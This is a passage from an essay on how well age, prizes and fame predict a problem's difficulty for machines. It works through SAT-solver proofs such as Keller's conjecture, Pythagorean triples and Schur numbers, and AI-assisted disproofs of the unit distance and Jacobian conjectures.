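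Kisielewicz and Łysakowska took until 2017 to get from six offsets to three in Keller's conjecture, but this only halved the solver's work, from 82 processor hours to 43. The 2013 result was already enough for a solver to settle the conjecture, though according to Brakensiek and colleagues the early papers did not say explicitly that checking G(7,6) was sufficient. Part of the six-year wait attributed to solvers in the table may therefore have been due to nobody noticing that a solver could settle it.

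Even the step from 64 offsets to 6 may not have been essential. By the paper's formulas, G(7,64) would need 258,048 variables and about 5.8 million conditions, which is large but not absurd for a SAT solver. The paper reports no attempt at it. If a solver could manage it, the human reduction was complete in 1990, and most of the next 29 years were spent waiting for solvers and for someone to use them.

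Age also fails to rank two cases of Keller's conjecture. Dimension 8 was open for 72 years before Mackey refuted the conjecture there, and dimension 7 for 89, so by age dimension 7 looks slightly harder. But dimension 8 was harder for the solver that Brakensiek and colleagues used. The solver settled dimension 7, but without Mackey's clique it could not finish the search for a counterexample in dimension 8, although Mackey had found one 17 years earlier. Given the clique, it confirmed the counterexample in less than a second. The researchers were only testing their encoding in dimension 8, and more work on symmetry breaking might have helped.

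### Was the reduction the real difficulty?

If the reduction was the hard part, these cases show only that machines are good at long calculations, which was already known. The computers in Illinois could have done nothing with Guthrie's question by itself, but they could usually test a given pattern within a few days. For both problems, the machine hours in the table measure only the work that remained after people had done the reduction.

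The history of the four-colour theorem supports this reply. Half a century after Appel and Haken's proof, the published proofs still follow the plan that Heesch described in the 1940s. Since nobody has replaced that plan, it was presumably hard to find.

In 1976, though, the reduction and the calculation were intertwined, so it would be wrong to say that people did the hard part and the machine did the easy part. Appel and Haken could improve their discharging rules only because the computer's results kept showing which patterns failed, and their earlier program had produced strategies of its own. But the program did not find the reduction. It worked within Heesch's plan, using tricks that the two men had supplied, and they carried out the final discharging without it.

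The calculation was not easy in any absolute sense either. Checking a single hard pattern by hand would have taken a person years, and there were hundreds more. That made the calculation practically impossible for people, though it was easy for a computer. People found the plan difficult, but no computer of the time could have produced it. This fits the view that difficulty depends on the solver, although here the contrast is between two parts of one proof. So the reply refutes the claim that the four-colour problem as a whole was easy for machines, but it does not show that difficulty can be measured on a single scale.

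A machine would settle the dispute if it found such a reduction unaided. It would have to start with only the statement of a problem about infinitely many cases, find a finite check that would settle the problem, prove that the check is sufficient, and carry it out. The proof of Erdős problem #1196 shows that a language model can find a productive opening without a hint, but that proof involved no reduction to a finite check.

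Neither the four-colour theorem nor Keller's conjecture would be a fair test of a current model, because it was trained on texts about Heesch's work and Keller graphs. For the four-colour theorem, it would be better to test a model trained only on texts from before 1948, if anyone could build a capable one from so little material. Otherwise the test needs an open problem for which nobody has yet proposed a finite reduction.

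A partial success would be informative too. The history of Keller's conjecture provides a ready-made series of hints, of the kind that Gowers uses to measure difficulty:

1. Consider only tilings that repeat.
2. Turn the tilings into cliques in a graph.
3. Limit the number of offsets.
4. Fix some of the points by symmetry.

The solver needed all four hints in 2019. An evaluator could give a machine a comparable problem with a similar series of hints, reveal them one at a time and record how many it needs. If it needed only the last one or two, it would be doing work that took mathematicians decades in Keller's case. If it needed them all, its success would be no more evidence that it can find reductions than the solver's was.

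## Boolean Pythagorean triples and the limits of finite search

People spent decades reducing Keller's conjecture to a finite problem before a SAT solver could work on it. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem needed almost no such preparation, and a SAT solver settled it in 2016. But a problem can be hard for machines even when a finite search can settle it. This search took about four years of processor time, even after a specialist had tuned the solver for it, and some searches that look smaller are still out of reach.

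A *Pythagorean triple* is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third (9 + 16 = 25). The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Colouring 3 and 4 red and 5 blue works for the first triple, but 5 also belongs to 5-12-13, and 12 also belongs to 9-12-15, so the choices soon constrain each other. Ronald Graham repeatedly offered $100 for a proof that no such colouring exists, according to *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016).

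To prove this, it is enough to find one number *n* for which no colouring of the numbers from 1 to *n* works. Before 2016 no one knew whether such an *n* existed. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) recounts that in 2008 two mathematicians used a custom program and hundreds of hours of computing to colour the numbers up to 1,344. By 2015 the record was 7,664. If the colouring could have continued forever, the search for *n* would never have ended, so people learned that the problem was finite only by solving it.

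### How a SAT solver works

A SAT solver's formula consists of *clauses*, each requiring at least one item in a short list to be true. In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle*, Marijn Heule, who designed the 2016 search, compares such a formula to a very big sudoku whose cells each hold a zero or a one. For the triples, each number has one variable, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3-4-5 gives one clause requiring at least one of its numbers to be red and another requiring at least one to be blue.

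The solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. Most of this work is *unit propagation*, which means that if all items but one in a clause are false, the last must be true. For example, if 7 and 24 are red, 25 must be blue because 7-24-25 is a triple. If 15 is also blue, 20 must be red because 15-20-25 is a triple. Since 20 belongs to other triples too, a single guess can fix the colours of many numbers.

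Some guesses lead to a conflict, where a number can be neither red nor blue. If 7 and 24 are red while 15 and 20 are blue, there is no colour left for 25. The solver traces the conflict back to these four colours and adds a clause that rules out the combination, so it can avoid the same conflict later. This method, *conflict-driven clause learning*, works very well when the problem has a *short refutation*, a derivation of a contradiction in relatively few steps, but tends to do poorly when there is none.

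A *look-ahead solver* chooses its guesses more carefully. Before it settles on a number, it tries coloring the number red and then blue, propagates each choice, and measures how much that simplifies the remaining problem. This takes time, which is wasted if a contradiction is close anyway. *Cube-and-conquer* uses a look-ahead solver to split the problem into many smaller ones, called cubes, until each is likely to have a short refutation, and then uses a clause-learning solver to solve the cubes.

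### The 2016 proof

Heule and his two co-authors proceeded in five steps:

1. A program of 19 lines wrote out the clauses for the numbers up to 7,825. Of these numbers, 6,494 belong to at least one triple, and the 9,472 triples gave 18,944 clauses.
2. They then simplified the formula. If a number belongs to only one triple, one can leave its colour until last and choose it to suit that triple, so the triple can be dropped. The triple 3-4-5 goes for this reason, because 3 belongs to no other. Dropping one triple may leave another number with only one, and so on. In the end 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses remained. Since red and blue are interchangeable, they also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs most often.
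3. The look-ahead solver split the problem into a million cubes, which took about 1,000 seconds. Each cube fixes the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers. It later split each cube again, which produced billions of smaller ones.
4. On 800 processor cores, the whole search took about two days. The splitting accounted for 21,900 processor hours and the clause-learning solver for 13,200.
5. The solver wrote out a proof for every cube, almost 200 terabytes in total. A separate program checked the proofs in about 16,000 processor hours, and a further proof showed that the cubes cover every possible colouring.

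The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other colour. Each of these pairs forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can have neither colour. But the paper has no short argument for why those four numbers must be coloured this way.

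The difficulty of the search depended heavily on the solver's design. The look-ahead solver gives each number a score for red and a score for blue, according to how much further propagation each colour is likely to cause, and multiplies the two. A split that helps on both sides therefore scores higher than a lopsided one, since 10 × 10 is more than 19 × 1. The standard settings for these scores came from work on random formulas, and trial runs with them gave an estimate of 300,000 processor hours for the whole search. After Heule adjusted the settings by hand, the search took about 35,000 hours.

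On five randomly chosen cubes, using a cruder score that only counts how many numbers get a colour took 3.5 to 7 times as long as using the tuned one. The 35,000 hours was not the minimum either. Heule and colleagues noticed that a different setting in the clause-learning solver often made it about a hundred times faster on the harder cases, but they kept the default for simplicity. The computing time the problem needed changed by a factor of more than eight within one project, while its age, prize and reputation stayed the same.

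Dean and Naibo class this result as brute force, but the solver worked through only billions of cases, whereas there are 2^3,745 ways to colour the remaining numbers, a figure with 1,128 digits. Propagation and well-chosen splits ruled out almost all of these colourings without the solver checking them individually.

Heule told Quanta Magazine that he has always solved open problems with mathematicians who had already thought about them for years, and that he would have made no progress alone. This describes the work on Keller's conjecture better than the work on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, where people contributed mostly to the solver. Heule hopes language models will learn to translate problems into good formulas for SAT solvers, which is the work he is known for.

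According to Heule, Timothy Gowers called the result "the most disgusting proof ever". The paper asks whether a proof that people can read exists. It also conjectures that a similar limit exists for every larger number of colours. It raises the possibility that each of these cases has only enormous proofs, whose size grows so quickly with the number of colours that the general statement cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If so, the general problem would be hard for any solver, even though a machine has settled its first case.

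### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In the 1930s Erdős conjectured that every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has infinite *discrepancy*. The discrepancy is the largest total, ignoring sign, that can be reached by choosing a step *d* and adding the terms in positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on, up to any stopping point. For example, the totals of the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, ... never exceed 1 with a step of 1, but with a step of 2 they are −1, −2, −3 and so on without end.

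For a limit of 1, a very short proof shows that no sequence of 12 signs stays within the limit. At each step size, the total must return to 0 after every second term, so the terms pair off with opposite signs. Terms 9 and 10 form such a pair with a step of 1, terms 10 and 12 with a step of 2, and terms 9 and 12 with a step of 3. Three signs cannot all be opposite to one another, so these three conditions rule out all 4,096 possible sequences.

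Nobody had a proof for a limit of 2 until 2014. A purpose-built program had already found a sequence of 1,124 terms within that limit. In *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, Konev and Lisitsa (2014) used a SAT solver to find a sequence of 1,160 terms and to prove that no sequence of 1,161 terms stays within the limit.

SAT solvers could not have gone on to finish the problem, because each run deals with one limit and there are infinitely many. Someone who had seen only this result might have expected otherwise. In 2015, when solvers had still not settled the third case, Terence Tao proved the conjecture for all limits by a theoretical argument.

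Tao's theorem implies that there is a longest sequence for a limit of 3, but it does not give the length. In 2014 a solver took three days to find a sequence of 13,000 terms. *On the Erdos Discrepancy Problem* (2014) raised the record from 17,000 to 127,645. In *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties*, Konev and Lisitsa (2014) proved that 127,645 is the exact maximum for *multiplicative* sequences. In the strictest kind, the sign in position 6 is the product of the signs in positions 2 and 3, and the same rule applies to every other product. The solver then chooses signs only for the roughly 12,000 primes in that range, because these determine all the others. It also checks only the totals for a step of 1, because every other step gives the same totals, possibly with the sign reversed.

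No exact maximum for sequences in general seems to have appeared by late 2026. The maximum could be far above 127,645. For a limit of 2, the longest multiplicative sequence has 344 terms, less than a third of the overall maximum of 1,160, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

In the same paper, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, searched for long sequences with a limit of 2. Without human guidance, its progress began to slow at a length of 200, while a SAT solver had reached 1,160 more than a decade earlier. However, AlphaEvolve is used on many kinds of problem and is not specialised for this one.

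### Schur numbers five and six

In the 1910s Issai Schur studied a similar question about sums. The Schur number S(*k*) is the largest *n* for which one can sort the numbers from 1 to *n* into *k* groups so that no group contains *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* may be equal. With two groups the answer is 4, and propagation alone proves it. If 1 is in the first group, 2 must be in the second, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be in the first, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be in the second, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot go in either group, because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5.

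The Schur numbers for one to five groups, S(1) to S(5), are 1, 4, 13, 44 and 160. Heule established the value of S(5) in *Schur Number Five* (2017), a century after Schur's work, also using cube-and-conquer. The compressed proof is more than two petabytes, over ten times the size of the proof for the triples, and checking it took about 36 years of processor time. Heule writes in the same paper that finding S(6) "might be beyond any computational method".

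The value of S(6) is still unknown in late 2026. A search in 2000 showed that it is at least 536, and this remained the record until 22 October 2026, when Chen, Zhu and Long (2026), in *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number*, raised the bound to 537. They did this partly by requiring symmetry. In most of their solutions, *x* and 538 − *x* are always in the same group, which leaves 269 free choices instead of 537.

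Assuming this kind of symmetry can help find a solution, but it cannot prove that none exists. A valid arrangement for six groups is not guaranteed to read the same in both directions, so if a symmetric search for an arrangement up to 538 failed, an asymmetric one could still exist. Considering only multiplicative sequences in the discrepancy problem has the same drawback, so an exact bound for them does not settle the general question. In the triples problem, however, the colours are interchangeable, so a proof can fix the colour of 2,520 without losing generality.

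A slight change to the rules makes the five-group case hard again. In the *weak* Schur problem, *a* and *b* must be different, so 1 and 2 may be in the same group. According to the 2017 paper, this version would probably be much harder, even though the numbers involved seemed only a little larger. In the original problem, placing a number immediately excludes its double from the same group, but in the weak version the solver must place two numbers before it can exclude anything, so propagation starts later.

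Mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that the weak Schur number for five groups was 196. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives an explicit arrangement of the numbers up to 207, so the conjecture is false. An earlier source also has an arrangement of that length. The final formula has 1,035 variables and 56,334 clauses, which is fewer variables than the triples formula has. Nobody has shown that 208 is impossible, so the exact value is still unknown.

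### The Ramsey number R(5,5)

R(5,5) is the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. It is at least 43, because Geoffrey Exoo found an arrangement of 42 people with neither group in 1989. Angeltveit and McKay (2024) proved the best upper bound, 46, in *R(5,5) ≤ 46*. The question is finite, since only parties of 43, 44 and 45 people remain to be decided.

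To exclude a party of 46, Angeltveit and McKay considered each guest's acquaintances. No four acquaintances of a guest can all know one another, because together with the guest they would make five. No five can all be strangers either. A group that meets these conditions has at most 24 people, but there are about 2.9 × 10^19 such groups, far too many to list. By comparing the numbers of acquainted pairs around different guests, they showed that it was enough to study about 376,000 groups with unusually many acquainted pairs, along with the versions of those groups in which acquaintances and strangers are swapped.

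They then took two guests who know each other and used SAT solvers to test whether the groups around them could be parts of one party. McKay's version of the computation started with about 12 million combinations, of which 15,248 remained after the first round, 17 after the second and none after the third.

Angeltveit's computation took about 30 years of processor time, and McKay's independent repetition took about 50. The work lowered the upper bound on the Ramsey number R(5,5) from 48 to 46. Angeltveit and McKay believe that lowering it further will require new theory, because the same method would take too much computing. *A Computer-Assisted Proof that R(5,10;5,8)=21 for the Generalized Threshold Ramsey Number* (October 2026) still gives the range as 43 to 46.

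A closely related number is known, for the case where the five strangers may include one pair who know each other. *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K_5, K_5-e)* (Angeltveit, 2026) showed, again with the help of SAT solvers, that a party of 30 is then enough and one of 29 is not. A machine can settle this problem and not the original, though the two statements look much alike. A party of 30 has 435 pairs of guests, while a party of 43 has 903.

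### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

Mathematicians believe that Hadamard matrices, the square arrays of +1s and −1s described earlier, exist for every order divisible by 4. The smallest order without a known example was 268 until 1985, then 428 and then 668. Alpöge and two colleagues found a matrix of order 668 with Claude in August 2026, and their announcement also gave matrices for the eleven other missing orders below 2,000.

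Checking the new Hadamard matrices is trivial, and Nechita (2026) describes doing it on his phone in *New Hadamard matrices*. The announcement did not explain how the team had found the matrices, so Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from them in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*.

Four sequences of 166 signs generate the matrix of order 668, apart from a border four entries wide. For each sequence, one can compare every sign with the sign a fixed number of places later, wrapping around at the end, and subtract the number of mismatches from the number of matches. The four results must add up to −4 for every distance. A search therefore has to choose 664 signs instead of the matrix's 446,224 entries, but the number of possibilities still has 200 digits, and the sequences show no further symmetry at this order.

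The matrix of order 1,676 has more than six times as many entries, but it may have been easier to find. It also comes from four sequences, each with 418 signs, but the positions in each sequence are divided into 42 groups, and all positions in a group have the same sign. That leaves only 168 signs to choose. The team presumably imposed this pattern, as Chen's team did with its symmetry, and risked that no solution would fit it.

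The team has not disclosed how it found the matrix of order 668 or how much computing it used, so it is impossible to say how hard the problem was for a machine. Nechita guesses that the team combined new ideas, a very strong model and a lot of computing. Another project in 2026 used a neural network to guide its search and reached order 252. Epoch AI had listed the order 668 matrix among its open problems and provisionally marked it as solved by AI. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved by actively directing a model.

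The months after the announcement also provided some evidence for the attention view. By October, Egan's team and others had found matrices for 38 more orders below 10,000. Kumar obtained thirteen of them without a search, from an existing theorem of Seberry and Yamada. These orders had apparently remained open because nobody had applied the theorem to them. No matrix is yet known for 95 orders below 10,000, the smallest of which is 2,396.

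### What makes a search expensive

The table gives the number of possibilities for each search before symmetry or propagation removes any. For open questions, the number is for the smallest undecided case.

| Search | Raw possibilities | Digits in that number | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's conjecture, dimension 7, three offsets | 3^896 | 428 | Ruled out in 43 processor hours |
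| Pythagorean triples up to 7,825 | 2^3,745 | 1,128 | Ruled out in about 35,000 processor hours |
| Discrepancy limit of 2, 1,161 terms | 2^1,161 | 350 | Ruled out in 2014 |
| Discrepancy limit of 3 | At least 2^127,646 | At least 38,426 | Open |
| Five Schur groups up to 161 | 5^161 | 113 | Ruled out; 36 processor years to check |
| Six Schur groups up to 538 | 6^538 | 419 | Open |
| R(5,5), party of 43 | 2^903 | 272 | Open |
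| Hadamard matrix of order 668, four sequences | 2^664 | 200 | Found; cost undisclosed |

Raw size is a poor guide to how much computation a problem needs. The search for five Schur groups has the smallest number in the table, yet checking its proof took about twenty times as long as checking the proof for the triples, whose number is more than a thousand digits longer. The number of variables is also a poor guide. Keller's formula had more than ten times as many variables as the triples formula but took less than a hundredth of the time, although the two ran on different computers.

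Symmetry explains part of this. Keller's problem has many symmetries that a search can exploit, but the triples have only the exchange of red and blue, which halves the work. Even many symmetries may not be enough. Renaming the guests at a party of 43 gives at most 43! equivalent versions of each arrangement, a number with 53 digits. The number of arrangements that differ by more than the guests' names therefore still has about 220 digits.

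Propagation matters at least as much. When there are only two colours, a number that cannot be red must be blue, which can then force the colours of other numbers. The Schur problem has five groups, so the solver must rule out four of them before a number's place is certain, and it has to guess more often before it can deduce anything. This is probably the main reason why the Schur search took so much computation despite looking small.

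The hardest factor to judge in advance is whether short refutations exist. Three conditions are enough to refute a discrepancy limit of 1, but the problem's statement doesn't show that a limit of 2 will need a computer, and one can find out only by trying. The estimate of 300,000 hours for the triples came from trial runs. *Schur Number Five* describes a quick test that estimates how hard each part of a problem will be, which helped to divide the search into millions of manageable parts.

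A problem's age contains none of this information. Erdős's conjecture covers every limit, so the cases of 1, 2 and 3 are equally old, but the first takes three lines, the second took a SAT solver, and the third is still open. Schur numbers and Hadamard matrices also include equally old cases that differ in difficulty. The Hadamard matrix of order 1,024 has had a simple construction since the nineteenth century, while the order 2,396 has none.

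A prize is no better a guide to difficulty. Graham offered $100 for a proof that the colouring must fail somewhere, wherever that was. A student might have found the proof in an afternoon if the colouring had failed at 50, but the same search would have been hopeless if it had failed only in the billions. Graham could not have known the point of failure when he offered the prize, because finding it was part of the problem.

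## The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures as tests of fame and prizes

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in July a mathematician working with Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Unlike Schur numbers and Pythagorean triples, which few mathematicians ever worked on, these conjectures were among the best-known problems in their fields. The results therefore test whether a problem is likely to be hard for AI if many able people have tried it for decades and an expert has offered money for a solution. Every attempt to prove either conjecture was bound to fail, because both were false.

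### Erdős's question about equal distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives each inner point four such neighbours, or about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found that a different distance in the same grid gives more pairs. The point (0,0) is at distance √65 from (1,8), (4,7), (7,4), (8,1) and twelve other grid points, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns that distance into one unit, so most points in a large grid have 16 neighbours.

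The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes are one more than a multiple of 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But each added prime also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger. The number of neighbours therefore grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every ε greater than zero, *n* points have fewer than *n*^(1+ε) unit distances once *n* is large enough. He could prove only an upper bound of about *n*^(3/2), which holds because two circles of radius one cross in at most two points, so no two points can both be at distance one from the same three others. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to about *n*^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has lowered the exponent since.

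The unit distance problem was hard by the usual indicators. Alon and colleagues quote a standard book on discrete geometry that calls it possibly the best known problem in its field. Erdős offered $300 for a solution in 1982 and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. He would have paid for either a proof or a disproof, though he always believed the conjecture and wrote that it would be very difficult to prove if true.

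### How the disproof works

The disproof treats each point (*a*, *b*) of the plane as the complex number *a* + *bi*. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has length 1. Suppose *U* is a set of numbers of length 1, and *W* is a set of points such that adding a member of *U* to a member of *W* usually gives another member of *W*. Then most points of *W* have about as many neighbours one unit away as *U* has members.

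We can describe Erdős's grid this way. The prime 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Similarly, 13 gives (5 + 12*i*)/13. Using more primes makes *U* larger, but the common denominator also grows, so *W* must be a finer grid with many more points.

The OpenAI model's proof keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system instead. A *number field* consists of the ordinary fractions together with the solutions of some polynomial equation and everything one can build from them by arithmetic. Its *degree* is how many fractions it takes to write down one of its numbers. Numbers of the form *a* + *bi* need two. In the simplified version that the nine mathematicians published, the argument runs roughly as follows:

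1. Take one prime, such as 101, and a field of degree 2*f* in which it splits into *f* pairs of factors like 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*. Each pair offers a separate choice, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with *f*, while the denominator stays the same.
2. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number in the field, and the loss could cancel the gain. It stays small enough if a quantity called the root discriminant, which measures how thinly the field's whole numbers are spread, does not grow with the degree. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich supplies an endless sequence of such fields in which 101 keeps splitting completely.
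3. A field of this kind fits into the complex plane in *f* essentially different ways, so each of its numbers has *f* complex coordinates. Let *W* contain the numbers with the chosen denominator whose coordinates all stay below a fixed size.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each number, which projects *W* onto the plane. No two numbers land on the same point. In these fields a number that has length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so the unit distances survive the projection.

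Both the number of points and the number of neighbours now grow exponentially with *f*, so the number of neighbours is a fixed power of the number of points. As an invented example, suppose there are 100^*f* points with 2^*f* neighbours each. For *f* = 10, that is 10^20 points with 1,024 neighbours each, and for *f* = 20 it is 10^40 points with about a million each. The number of unit distances is then roughly *n*^1.15 however large *n* becomes, which contradicts the conjecture.

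The real gain is far smaller. The nine mathematicians work out an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. A plain row of points already has an average of two neighbours per point, but with this exponent the formula guarantees that average only when the number of points has about 5 × 10^36 digits. The formula is crude, and according to Quanta Magazine people improved the result substantially within weeks. Still, nobody could have found this construction by drawing points and counting.

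The model's own version was more complicated because it used many primes at once and had to balance their number against the root discriminant. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough.

### Why people missed it

Bloom lists four things that had to come together in one good mathematician:

- spending significant time on the conjecture
- seriously trying to disprove it, although Erdős kept saying it was true
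- believing that other number fields were worth a long exploration
- knowing enough class field theory, the branch of number theory behind step 2, to see that existing theorems would finish the job

If one able mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The real share was probably smaller, because the people who met the first condition mostly did not meet the last. The number theorists Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar had never come across the problem until they saw its solution. The problem was famous mainly in combinatorics and discrete geometry, so a count of the people who had tried it would have included few who knew the right tools.

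Sawin describes a calculation that would have discouraged even someone who did. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another number field, keep it fixed and let the grid grow. The main terms of the calculation are the same for every field, and the result is Erdős's original bound. Since the degree of the field makes no visible difference, there seems to be no reason to try fields of higher and higher degree. The improvement appears only if one fixes the size of the window and lets the degree grow.

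Jacob Tsimerman came closest. Boris Alexeev had suggested that he look for a counterexample based on a varying family of number fields, and he briefly tried families of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found that construction "scary" because it requires choosing the size of the primes, the size of the window and how completely the primes split, and each choice affects the others. He made no progress and stopped. He received a Fields Medal two months after the disproof, so lack of ability does not explain his failure.

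Daniel Litt's more general explanation is that people had anchored on a belief about the answer. Gowers, for example, says he expected somebody to prove the unit distance conjecture eventually, and that he took it as a sign when Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely proved a related conjecture of Erdős's. That conjecture, about how many different distances *n* points must determine, would follow from the unit distance conjecture.

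Gowers also tried to write down the hints from which an expert could rebuild the disproof. The first is to look for a counterexample. The second, also very general, is to move from the square grid to other number systems. Sawin supplied the third, which is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin thought this would help a great deal but probably would not reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers thinks the full list would still be fairly short, even allowing for how surprising the first hint was. He guesses that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer list, though he admits he is speculating wildly.

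### Was the problem easier than its record?

The unit distance problem may never have been as hard as its age, prize and reputation suggested. The simplified proof is only a few pages long, and Victor Wang says that readers need only the algebraic number theory from a first or second graduate course to follow it. Its main ideas had already been published. Coding theorists had used the same kind of infinite sequence of fields, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose.

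Wood holds the strongest version of this view. She believes the experts who commented on the proof would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time searching as they spent reading the model's solution.

Alon instead emphasizes that the AI did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do. Whatever the reasons, he considers the result an outstanding achievement. Shankar thinks the model showed that it can have original ideas and carry them out.

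Wood's claim is plausible, but it assumes that her group would have started with two things that people working on the problem had lacked, the instruction to find a counterexample and the right specialists. She says that without the model's solution nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group. The group would also have judged the remaining work in hindsight, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His own attempt is the closest thing to a test of Wood's claim, and it failed, although he worked alone and only briefly.

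As far as is known, nobody gave the model Gowers's hints. According to Gowers, people only trained it and gave it the problem. Shankar read the record of its reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It went through many ideas quickly and became methodical once it reached the one that worked. It is therefore hard to call the problem simply easy, because people had failed to find the right start for 80 years, even though the work left after it was moderate.

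The two readings are therefore compatible. The problem was easier than its record suggested for any solver that looked for a counterexample among high-degree number fields, as OpenAI's model did. Claude Mythos may have done so too. Liu reports that days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. But by then the public knew that the conjecture was false, so an attempt that began after the announcement would already have had Gowers's first hint.

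A single success is also weak evidence of how often such a model succeeds. Wood points out that the result leaves out all the times when AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

Erdős's $500 prize was a poor guide to the difficulty of resolving the unit distance conjecture. He expected the conjecture to be true, so he presumably chose the sum with a proof in mind, but no proof was possible because the conjecture is false. The sum may have been fair for the proof he imagined, but it had nothing to do with the difficulty of a disproof that neither he nor anyone else had thought of.

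A group of four that included Bloom used techniques related to the new method to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. But Sawin sees serious obstacles to using the construction for the number of different distances, or for unit distances in three-dimensional space. In the first problem, a fixed prime can contribute only a factor slightly above 1 for each of its parts, about 1.01 for the prime 101, which is too little to offset the losses. Someone rating these problems by how well known they are would have been unlikely to guess which would be solved.

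### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller, who also posed the conjecture about cubes, stated the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a point using formulas that involve only addition and multiplication. One such map of the plane sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). A map's *Jacobian determinant* is a formula, built from its derivatives, for how much the map stretches small areas or volumes near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map sends distinct points close to that point to distinct places.

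According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the map, so no two points land in the same place. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes it. With one variable the conjecture is easy to prove, because a polynomial whose derivative is constant is a straight line. With two or more variables, the question is whether a polynomial map that can be undone near every point can also be undone as a whole.

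The Jacobian conjecture is also notorious for its many announced proofs that contained errors. The conjecture is false for three or more variables, so nobody could have repaired a proof of the general case. Someone estimating the problem's difficulty would naturally have taken the failed proofs as a warning, but they were little evidence of how hard it would be to find a counterexample.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It is a degree-7 map in three complex variables. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere and that it sends three different points to the same point. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample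 in every higher dimension.

Checking the counterexample takes only algebra. One writes out the nine derivatives, expands the determinant, confirms that everything except −2 cancels, and puts the three points into the formulas. Someone had checked it in Lean by the next morning, and Liu mentions a separate verification within a day in Isabelle, another language for formal proofs.

Finding the map is much harder than checking it. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has up to 120 coefficients, so a map made of three of them has up to 360. The determinant can have up to 1,330 coefficients, and all but one of them must be zero. A fully general search would therefore have to solve 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns, with no guarantee that any solution sends two points to the same place. Nobody knew in advance that degree 7 would be enough. So it seems that a program could not have found the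 map by trying candidates blindly.

People did part of the work. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge, who according to Roytburg has spent a decade using algorithms on such calculations. Alpöge chose to look for a counterexample, or at least was willing to accept one. His account of who found what is much less detailed than the one he later gave for the Riemann hypothesis. The case shows that a mathematician with Claude could find the map, but not what Claude would have done with the problem statement alone.

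Mathew told Roytburg that one can check the result but that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story". Terence Tao published an explanation of the counterexample two days after the announcement.

The Jacobian conjecture is a weaker test of fame than it looks. Liu says that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case. The AI-assisted counterexample settled the other cases but not that one, which was still wide open in November 2026. If mathematicians concentrated on two dimensions, the attempts that gave the conjecture its reputation were partly attempts at a problem that the counterexample doesn't settle.

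### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is to determine whether, under the equations for fluid flow, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always keep doing so, or its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blowup*. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents had proved that blowup can happen.

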